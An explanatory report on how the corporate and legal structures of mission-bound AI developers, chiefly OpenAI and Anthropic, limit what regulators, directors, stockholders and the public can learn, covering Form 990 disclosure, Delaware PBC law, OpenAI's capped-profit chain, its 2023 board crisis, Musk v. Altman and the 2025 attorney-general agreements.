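# How the corporate structures of mission-bound AI companies affect what overseers can see

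## The legal forms, and who can demand information under each

Several leading AI developers began with a promise to serve the public as well as their investors, and wrote it into their legal form. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter. A trust with only a very small financial claim on Anthropic elects most of its directors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, held public benefit status for a time, then gave it up without an announcement. Each of these structures is an attempt at a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated public purpose.

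A mission lock is of little use unless overseers outside management can tell whether it is working. These overseers are attorneys general, tax and securities regulators, courts, independent directors, trustees, stockholders and the public. The companies' intricate structures may hinder them in two ways. The structures may cause opacity, meaning that an overseer cannot learn a fact needed to judge whether the company is keeping to its mission. They may also offer workarounds, which are steps that use the structure to avoid a constraint without openly removing it. Determining whether they do either requires some law, mostly from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, and California, where they have their headquarters.

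### Why a charity may not pay out its profits

A charity may earn a profit, but it may not hand that profit to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar and economist, called this rule the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). The rule bars dividends but allows salaries and fair payment for services.

Hansmann explains the rule as a response to contract failure. A donor who pays for food to reach people overseas, for example, cannot see whether it arrives, so she cannot hold the supplier to the bargain. A supplier who may keep the difference has an incentive to send less. Forbidding the supplier's controllers to keep it removes much of that incentive, so the legal form substitutes for information the donor lacks.

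*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes this as the leading economic theory of nonprofits. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that rankings now give students plenty of information about universities, while dental practices mostly run for profit even though their patients can judge very little. Its alternative gives more weight to an organisation's purpose. The older theory still fits AI developers rather well, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory can judge how carefully it tests a model before release.

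Donors cannot watch the charity, so section 12598 of the California Government Code (2024) gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. Under section 12588, the attorney general may require any trustee, corporation "or other person" to testify under oath and produce books and papers. That wording covers a charity's subsidiaries and the companies it contracts with. Charities formed in other states come under the same supervision if they do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states.

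According to the California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities*, an investigation takes between six months and a few years, and the office resolves many problems informally. In serious cases it can sue to recover money, remove directors or dissolve the charity. A charity formed in California needs the attorney general's written consent to convert into a business corporation, and must give 20 days' notice before selling substantially all of its assets. The office keeps its findings confidential unless it brings a formal enforcement action, so outsiders cannot tell whether a charity passed an investigation or settled quietly.

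The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, enforces the same boundary through the tax exemption. A charity's earnings may not go to insiders (private inurement), and the charity may not operate for the benefit of private interests more generally (private benefit). A charity that breaches either ban can lose its exemption, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* explains. A milder penalty is an excise tax on the insider who received too much, which EY (2025) puts at 25% of the excess. The IRS's internal manual on *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* states that in practice the agency would revoke an exemption only once an organisation no longer operates as a charity.

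### How a charity can control a business

A charity can't distribute profits (the nondistribution constraint), so it has no shares to sell. To raise money from investors, it needs a subsidiary that can issue stock, and it must keep control of that subsidiary. Investors may lawfully take returns from the subsidiary because the nondistribution constraint binds only the charity. The charity must use its own portion of the profits for its charitable purposes.

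The weak point is transactions between the charity and its subsidiary. If the charity licenses its research to the subsidiary for less than the research is worth, it moves value to the investors without paying a dividend. The California Attorney General therefore lists sales of charitable assets at an unfair price among the matters to investigate. Joint ventures, in which a charity shares control with a business partner, have separate tax tests, which matter most in the hospital cases.

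The public learns about such a group mainly from Form 990, the annual tax return of a US charity. A charity must keep each return, including its schedules, open to inspection for three years, though most charities may withhold donors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. Schedule R of the form covers related organisations. For a taxable subsidiary, the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* list its name, address, main activity, legal home, the entity that directly controls it, the percentage the charity owns, and the charity's share of its income and year-end assets. These entries don't describe the subsidiary's contracts or decisions. The subsidiary's own tax return stays private because federal law makes returns confidential by default and, as the IRS's *Publicity and Disclosure of Form 990*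 explains, charities' returns are the exception. If the subsidiary is a partnership, the charity does not have to disclose the Schedule K-1 that reports the charity's share of the partnership's results.

A subsidiary appears on Schedule R only if the nonprofit filing the form controls it. For a stock corporation, the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) define control as owning more than 50% of the stock, by voting power or by value. Ownership percentages multiply down a chain of companies, so a business can drop off the form when the nonprofit's indirect share falls to 50% or less.

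### The Delaware public benefit corporation

AI companies use the abbreviation PBC in the Delaware sense of "public benefit corporation," which is a for-profit company with stockholders. In California, the same term means a nonprofit that may not distribute gains to anyone.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute assigns no weights to these, so a board can comply while nearly always favouring either its stockholders or the mission, provided its decisions are informed, disinterested and not ones that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a director without a conflict of interest fails to strike the balance, the rules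 on liability and indemnity do not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise, so the company can shield directors from damages.

The public benefit gives directors no duty to the people the mission is supposed to help, and only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. In a PBC worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion in stock before listing but only $2 million, or 0.002%, afterward. The company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders.

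Stockholders can ask for more, because Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets them inspect a corporation's books and records for a proper purpose. Lawyers regularly use this right to gather evidence before suing directors, according to Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*. Courts had let such requests cover old emails and text messages, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). An amendment that Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025 narrowed the right to a fixed list, which includes board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, three years of annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. If a company keeps no minutes, the court may order it to produce the functional equivalent. To get other specific records, a stockholder must show a compelling need and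 prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. The company may demand confidentiality for whatever it hands over.

### Special shares and purpose trusts

Delaware also lets a company use its certificate of incorporation to create a class of stock whose holders elect one or more directors, even if that class has almost no claim on profits. Founders can use such stock to keep control, but a mission-bound company can instead issue it to a charity or a trust whose purpose is the mission.

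Most private trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them, and an attorney general can enforce a charitable trust. A purpose trust exists to achieve an aim and need not have beneficiaries or be charitable, so Section 3556 of Delaware's trust law provides for an "enforcer", appointed by the trust's terms or, failing that, by the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, approved in August 2025, allows the terms to give one person exclusive standing to enforce the trust. Someone with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer unless the terms allow it. The people who write a purpose trust can therefore choose who will enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its legal designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe in *Anthropic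 Long-Term Benefit Trust*, combines this form with a special share class.

Holders of special stock have the ordinary stockholder's right of inspection, plus any information rights they negotiate by contract. The directors they elect can see more, because Section 220 lets any director inspect the corporation's records for a purpose related to the job. If the company thinks the purpose is improper, it has to prove that. The right applies only to the corporation on whose board the director sits, so someone who serves only on a parent charity's board cannot use it at the subsidiary.

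### Who may demand what

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form, which anyone can read, sets out the company's business, risks, audited accounts and dealings with insiders. The company attaches its material contracts, sometimes with commercially sensitive terms blacked out. A group with a charity at the top and a listed company below files both Form S-1, which covers the company, and Form 990, which covers the charity, so neither document describes the whole group. SEC staff check whether investors have the facts, but they have no mandate to make a company keep its mission.

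| Overseer | What it may demand | From which entity | Does the answer become public? | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general (California's powers) | Sworn testimony, books, papers, evidence of assets | The charity, its subsidiaries, their contract partners | Only if the office brings a formal action | Sue to recover assets, remove directors or dissolve the charity; refuse consent to some conversions |
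| IRS | Tax returns and supporting records | Every taxpayer in the group | Form 990 yes; a taxable subsidiary's return no | Tax insiders' excess benefits; revoke the exemption |
| SEC | Form S-1, then regular reports; evidence in investigations | The company selling shares | Filings yes; investigations mostly no | Hold up the offering; sue over misleading statements |
| Stockholder of a PBC | Minutes, board materials, accounts, independence questionnaires | The PBC and, within limits, its subsidiaries | Usually not, unless a lawsuit follows | Sue over the balancing duty, with 2% of the shares (or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed) |
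| Director | Corporate records relevant to the role | The corporation on whose board the director sits | No | Vote, replace executives, resign |
| Charity or trust holding special shares | A stockholder's rights, plus any its contracts add | The company that issued the shares | No | Elect different directors; remove sitting ones where the charter allows |
| Enforcer of a purpose trust | What the trust's terms and the court allow | The trust | Usually not | Ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the terms |
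| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | The parties, and others by subpoena | Largely, unless the judge seals it | Issue orders, award damages, undo transactions |
| The public | Form 990 | The charity | Already public | Complain to the attorney general |

These rights are a minimum, and an overseer with bargaining power can get more by agreement, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI in 2025.

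### Complexity, secrecy and weak enforcement

An overseer may miss something or let it pass because of complexity, secrecy or weak enforcement. People tend to blame all three on "the structure", but they need different remedies. Complexity means that a fact is scattered across many entities and contracts or falls between two reporting rules. Secrecy means that someone withholds a document. Weak enforcement means that the overseer knows the facts and does not act. Simplifying the group helps with complexity and publication helps with secrecy, but neither helps with weak enforcement when an attorney general's office has too few lawyers.

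An invented group shows how these forms combine. The Lantern Foundation, a Delaware charity with offices in San Francisco, owns 80% of Lantern Models, an unlisted PBC that builds AI systems. Outside investors own the rest, the largest holding 3%. Lantern Models is a limited partner with a 60% interest in Lantern Compute, a partnership that runs its data centres, and can replace the partnership's manager. Lantern Compute has signed a side contract with Norcloud, a Californian supplier. Under the contract, which has a confidentiality clause, Norcloud provides cheap chips, and Lantern Compute must pay it $500 million if Lantern Models ever postpones a release by more than 30 days. Anyone at Lantern who wants to hold back a model for two months of safety testing may not know that the delay would trigger this payment.

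A member of the public who reads the foundation's Form 990 will find Lantern Models on Schedule R, but not Lantern Compute. The foundation owns 80% of Lantern Models, which owns 60% of Compute, so the foundation's indirect stake is 48%, below the 50% threshold. The IRS instructions include an example with exactly these figures. Compute would appear if the foundation owned 84% of Lantern Models, which would raise the indirect stake to 50.4%, or if Lantern Models were one of three general partners in Compute. The IRS receives returns from all three entities, so it knows that Compute exists. But a penalty that nobody has yet had to pay may never appear on a tax return, and Norcloud is not an insider.

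The investor with 3% may inspect the board papers of Lantern Models, which will include the Norcloud contract if the board considered it. If only Compute's manager handled the contract, the investor must seek the subsidiary's records. Where the parent does not already hold those records, Delaware law bars an inspection that would breach an agreement with an outsider, and this one may well breach the confidentiality clause. The investor must also describe the records "with reasonable particularity", which is hard without knowing that the contract exists. A director of Lantern Models can see that company's own files more easily, but a director who sits only on the foundation's board must rely on the foundation's rights as a stockholder.

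The attorney general can demand the contract from any of the four organisations, and the confidentiality clause does not block a statutory demand. But the office has no reason to ask, because nothing in the Form 990 pointed to Compute. That reason would most likely come from an employee's complaint, which the office accepts anonymously. The SEC would see nothing until Lantern Models filed to sell shares. The accounts would then probably include Compute, and it would be hard to argue that a $500 million penalty was immaterial.

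The complexity of the structure explains why Compute is absent from the public return, and accounts for much of the investor's trouble. Secrecy, rather than complexity, keeps the contract from the public. Form 990 would not have reproduced the terms even if the foundation had no subsidiaries and had signed the same deal with Norcloud itself. If the attorney general obtained the contract, concluded that it undermined the mission and then let it stand for lack of staff, that would be a failure of enforcement, however complex the structure.

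## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2024

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc., and expected donations to pay for its research. By 2017 the founders had decided that computing power alone would cost billions of dollars a year, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk. They could not agree on who should control a for-profit arm, and Musk left the board in February 2018. The remaining directors then set up OpenAI L.P. beneath the charity, as a partnership that could take investors' money.

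OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a negotiated limit, and anything above it belonged to the charity. They signed documents accepting that the partnership's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the later operating agreement also committed the business to the mission. On paper, this bound the company to its mission more tightly than Delaware's PBC statute would, since the statute requires directors only to balance the mission against other interests.

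### The chain of companies

At first the chain was short. The charity owned OpenAI GP, LLC, the general partner (the partner that runs a partnership), and OpenAI GP ran OpenAI L.P. OpenAI rebuilt this around the turn of 2023, as Microsoft prepared a much larger investment. It formed OpenAI Global, LLC in December 2022 and turned OpenAI L.P. into OpenAI OpCo, LLC the following month. Ownership then ran like this:

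OpenAI, Inc. → OpenAI Holdings, LLC → OAI Corporation → OpenAI Global, LLC → OpenAI OpCo, LLC → OpenAI, LLC

Employees and most investors held stakes in OpenAI Holdings, while Microsoft held its stake in OpenAI Global. The chain of control was shorter and ran from the charity through OpenAI GP.

| Entity | What it did | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity, whose board governed the group | Form 990 each year; filings with California's attorney general |
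| OpenAI GP, LLC | Exercised the charity's control | An entry on the charity's Schedule R |
| Aestas Management Company, LLC | Held the equity units of employees and former employees | Form D, a short notice to the SEC of a private sale of securities |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Pooled the stakes of Aestas and various individuals | State registration, no accounts |
| OAI Corporation | Linked OpenAI Holdings to OpenAI Global | State registration, no accounts |
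| OpenAI Global, LLC | The capped-profit company, part-owned by Microsoft | State registration, no accounts |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Ran the business | State registration, lobbying reports |
| OpenAI, LLC | A subsidiary of the operating company | An entry on Schedule R |

Much of what outsiders know about this chain comes from Musk's lawsuit. In November 2025 the OpenAI defendants had to name their parent companies for the court. *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart by Domdomegg on Wikimedia Commons, combines their answers with SEC notices and foreign company registers. A California campaign filing by OpenAI (2026) also lists Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global.

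The names make the chain of companies harder to follow. Aestas Management Company was previously called OpenAI Holdings, LP, which is a different entity from OpenAI Holdings, LLC. Wikipedia dates OpenAI Global to 2019, more than three years before OpenAI formed it.

The charity's tax returns reveal little about the size of its stake in the business. The Schedule R for 2021, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), lists OpenAI GP, OpenAI L.P. and OpenAI, LLC, but leaves the columns for percentage ownership, share of income and share of assets blank. The only dealings it reports between the charity and the partnership are shared facilities, shared staff and reimbursed expenses, about $4 million in all. The 2023 return, as reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*, states that the charity "holds an interest" in the operating entities. ProPublica's *Openai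 Inc* lists the charity's total assets for 2024 as $14.7 million. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Our structure* put the charity's stake in the business at about $130 billion.

OpenAI could have used the form's space for notes to state a percentage or explain why a capped interest had none, so the number of entities doesn't explain the blank columns.

### What the cap was worth

TechCrunch illustrated the cap with an investor who put in $10 million in 2019. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so this one could take out up to $1 billion. The charity would receive anything the stake earned above that over its life, so it would get $2 billion if the stake earned $3 billion and nothing if it earned $900 million. The charity also held a capped stake, which it received in exchange for the assets it transferred to the partnership in 2019.

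The 100-fold figure applied only to that first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. In 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects the public evidence. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year. Microsoft could have taken $10 billion under a 10-fold cap, or $100 billion under a 100-fold cap, before the charity received anything from that investment. Without knowing which figure was closer to the actual cap, nobody outside could estimate the value of the charity's main financial asset.

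The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and The Economist attributed this to a rule change. OpenAI neither announced nor acknowledged the change, and the contract terms that would show whether the reports are right are not public. If the increases compounded, the cap after *n* increases would be 100 × 1.2ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the $10 million investment, assuming the stake earns $5 billion in total.

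| Annual increases | Cap (multiple of investment) | Most the investor may take | Left for the charity from $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 | 120 | $1.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 5 | 249 | $2.49 billion | $2.51 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $6.19 billion | Nothing |

If the cap instead rose by a flat 20 points a year, ten increases would bring it to 300 times and leave the charity $2 billion. With compounding, a stake that had not reached its cap by 2025, and then grew by no more than 20% a year, would never reach it, and the charity would receive no excess from that stake.

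OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock in October 2025, so the increases had almost no time to operate. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) observed that OpenAI still had not disclosed the details of the caps, without which nobody could fully assess what the charity gave up. The obstacle was simple secrecy, which a one-page list of investors' multiples would have removed. Unlike the public, California's attorney general had the power to demand such a list.

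### What the board was not told

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as a director. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days the board and Altman had agreed on his return. Most of the directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

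Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Sutskever, who had also voted to remove Altman, testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". So the board got much of its information from a colleague of Altman's who had decided to speak, and little through regular reporting.

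The directors would have learned most of this from a launch plan or an accurate list of safety reviews. The structure did weaken their right to inspect records, because it covered only the charity's own, and OpenAI OpCo, which built the models, was several tiers below. But the charity controlled the general partner, so the board could have ordered reports from any company in the chain if it had known what to ask for. The directors of a single company with the same chief executive could have known just as little.

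OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. When Toner spoke out, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited the review. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California's attorney general, lists the changes the company had made since: more independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a new committee on mission and strategy.

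A separate problem is that the board could not make the dismissal last, even though it had used its strongest power. The petitioners OpenAI was replying to blamed the employees' financial stakes in the for-profit company. OpenAI called that claim "outrageous" and said there was no reason to doubt that the staff's support was genuine. Either way, better information would not have helped the directors, who already believed they knew enough to act. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company had taken effective control of the charity.

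### The Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other outside partners. In February 2024 Axios reported that Altman was the fund's legal owner, although its name suggests that OpenAI owned it.

According to Toner, directors of the charity did not know that Altman owned OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, the general partner of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The general partner's ownership papers would have shown this, but donors, the public and tax officials who relied on the charity's return could not have learned it there, because Schedule R did not cover a company the charity did not control. The 2021 schedule lists no Startup Fund entity, and that omission may have been correct. The 2019 rule on directors' conflicts had a similar gap, since it covered stakes in the partnership and the fund was outside the partnership.

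OpenAI replied that, given the company's structure, putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. It said that Altman had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. An SEC filing of 29 March 2024 showed that he had handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. The fund changed owner but remained outside the charity's group. According to the November 2025 court disclosure that Domdomegg quotes, the fund's general partner still "has no parent corporation".

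The complexity of OpenAI's structure was a large part of the problem, because it made it convenient to put the fund in Altman's name, which kept the fund off the charity's tax return. But complexity doesn't explain why the board didn't know, since Altman could easily have told his fellow directors.

### The governing documents

For years OpenAI stated in its tax filings that anyone could ask to see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. Wired asked for them in December 2023, shortly after the board crisis. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations, Wired reported in January 2024. A spokesperson said that OpenAI followed industry standards and that since 2022 these had included not giving out further internal documents.

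OpenAI withheld the documents that would have helped the public oversee it. The bylaws set out how directors could be removed, and the conflict policy would have shown what Altman had to report about outside ventures such as the Startup Fund. OpenAI was probably within its rights, because federal law does not require a charity to release its current bylaws or conflict policy on request. The attorney general could still have required OpenAI to produce both.

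The corporate structure played no part in the refusal, since a charity with no subsidiaries could have refused in the same words. But it made the one document OpenAI released much less useful, because that financial statement left out the charity's subsidiaries.

### Exit agreements and vested equity

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the restriction existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. For some people this was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, declined to sign and expected to lose his equity.

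These agreements affected every outside overseer. Attorneys general, for example, depend on tips from insiders, and the agreements heavily penalized giving them. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published April 2023 documents with his signature that set up the company holding the employees' equity. The documents gave OpenAI broad power to cancel units or stop former employees from selling them. Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their units, and it released most of these employees from the ban on criticism.

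That letter, which Domdomegg also quotes, concerned units in Aestas Management Company. An outsider was unlikely to connect the name with OpenAI, and the company's Form D gives the basic facts of a share sale but not its contract terms. An employee who read only the exit agreement could also have missed the broader powers in the Aestas papers. If Altman's account is accurate, the paperwork was so intricate that the chief executive who signed it did not notice the clause. Even so, a contractual ban on mentioning the practice kept it from regulators and the public, and a company with one class of shares and no subsidiaries could have imposed the same ban.

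### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies in federal court in California, and he later added Microsoft. His central claim was that the defendants had taken a charity's assets for private gain. By April 2025 the list of corporate defendants had 21 names, including two for the same company before and after its conversion and 11 for entities belonging to the Startup Fund.

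A donor usually cannot enforce a charity's purposes, because that is the attorney general's job. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a stated purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block OpenAI's restructuring if such a trust existed, but that without one Musk would have no standing to object. In March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*) and refused him a preliminary injunction. She offered an early trial instead because of the public interest at stake.

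In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject four of Musk's claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment (OpenAI, 2025). She refused in a January 2026 order, published by FindLaw. OpenAI had argued that Musk lacked standing because he had donated through intermediary funds. According to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*, the judge answered that denying standing for that reason would weaken the enforcement of charitable trusts.

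The lawsuit revealed records that no charity filing would have contained. Brockman's private notes expressed doubt about the founders' commitment to remaining a nonprofit, and the judge wrote that they "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Microsoft's internal messages showed that its staff knew of donors' concerns. Some of the records helped OpenAI. In January 2016 Sutskever had proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk had agreed. In 2017 Musk had demanded majority ownership and control of a for-profit company, and his wealth manager had registered one for the purpose. That demand is hard to reconcile with the claim that a for-profit arm betrayed him, though it doesn't settle what OpenAI owed to the public.

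By the trial in April 2026, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The third remaining claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach, also failed.

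The Free Press Journal reported that the limitation periods were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from the filing date puts the cutoffs in August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. The jury concluded that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

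The outcome therefore depended on what one overseer had been able to see. OpenAI argued that the capped-profit company "was no secret". It had announced the company in a blog post and offered Musk equity beforehand, and on the day of the announcement Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI added that it had also reported the change to that office, citing a report dated 30 November 2020, more than 20 months after the announcement. OpenAI did not hide the company's existence, so the defence is fair on that point, but it does not cover the terms of the caps or the ownership of the Startup Fund. Musk had also been a co-chairman who could contact Altman directly, so his knowledge is a poor measure of what the public could find out.

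The jury never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, because the verdict form covered only whether Musk had sued in time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought his prospects were poor, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had ample evidence for its answer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case. They could act regardless of Musk's standing or timing, and they had agreed their own terms with OpenAI seven months before the verdict.

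## OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

The agreements replaced an earlier plan that would have ended the charity's control of OpenAI's business. The News International reported that in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on condition that it restructure. That December, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business. The charity would own shares in the PBC and pay for projects in health care, education and science, but would have no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

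OpenAI later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because the capped-profit company did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Some of them may have disliked the profit caps more than the complexity. Still, by OpenAI's account, the structure was hard to understand even for investors with lawyers to advise them.

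Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries. The same month, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The petition accused the charity of letting its assets be "diverted for private profit" and asked Bonta to block the restructuring, value the assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI.

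On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for this decision, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with both offices. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI answered the petition, writing that the charity was not contemplating a "conversion" and would not lose control. That was correct by then, but the petitioners had written in April, when the December plan was still in place.

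OpenAI's other arguments did not depend on timing. It said that the charity's assets were mainly its stakes in the capped-profit company, and that nobody had diverted them. It compared itself to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The petition cited precedents from the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies, but OpenAI said the statute behind those precedents did not apply to it. The point about the stakes is reasonable, but an outsider could not check the stakes' value without knowing the profit caps.

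Keeping control did not satisfy the critics, and in a May letter Not For Private Gain warned that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation gave them one. Bonta and Jennings obtained such a duty for safety decisions only. Bonta's office signed its memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October. Delaware's corporations office approved the PBC's certificate at 8:07 that morning, according to Harvard Business Services' *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Both attorneys general also announced the terms on 28 October, so outsiders had no chance to comment on the final text.

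The table below draws mainly on a comparison by Not For Private Gain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the business | Full, through the general partner | None beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the PBC's directors; approves safety decisions and some major changes |
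| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Charity's financial claim | A capped stake and all profits above investors' caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | About 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
| Charity's say over AGI | OpenAI had reserved AGI for the charity to govern | None | Only what its other powers give it |
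| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the charity | Almost none | The Foundation's powers and the agreed terms |

The two restructuring agreements match closely. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared them paragraph by paragraph, and the terms that appear only in California's agreement mostly concern OpenAI's presence in that state.

### Control through Class N stock

Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares called Class N stock. The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission clause or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or amend its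 certificate in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation sole power to appoint directors, but not sole power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI said that when the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the shares it does not own, which would require Microsoft's votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. If new share sales diluted the Foundation's stake to 10%, removal would take only 74% of the other shares.

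The PBC's October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, a new rule that the memorandum does not mention. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. On a board with seven non-employee directors, the change means five votes instead of four. The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors who refused, though that would be slower. An analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness in *Musk v. Altman*, revealed the rule seven months later, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

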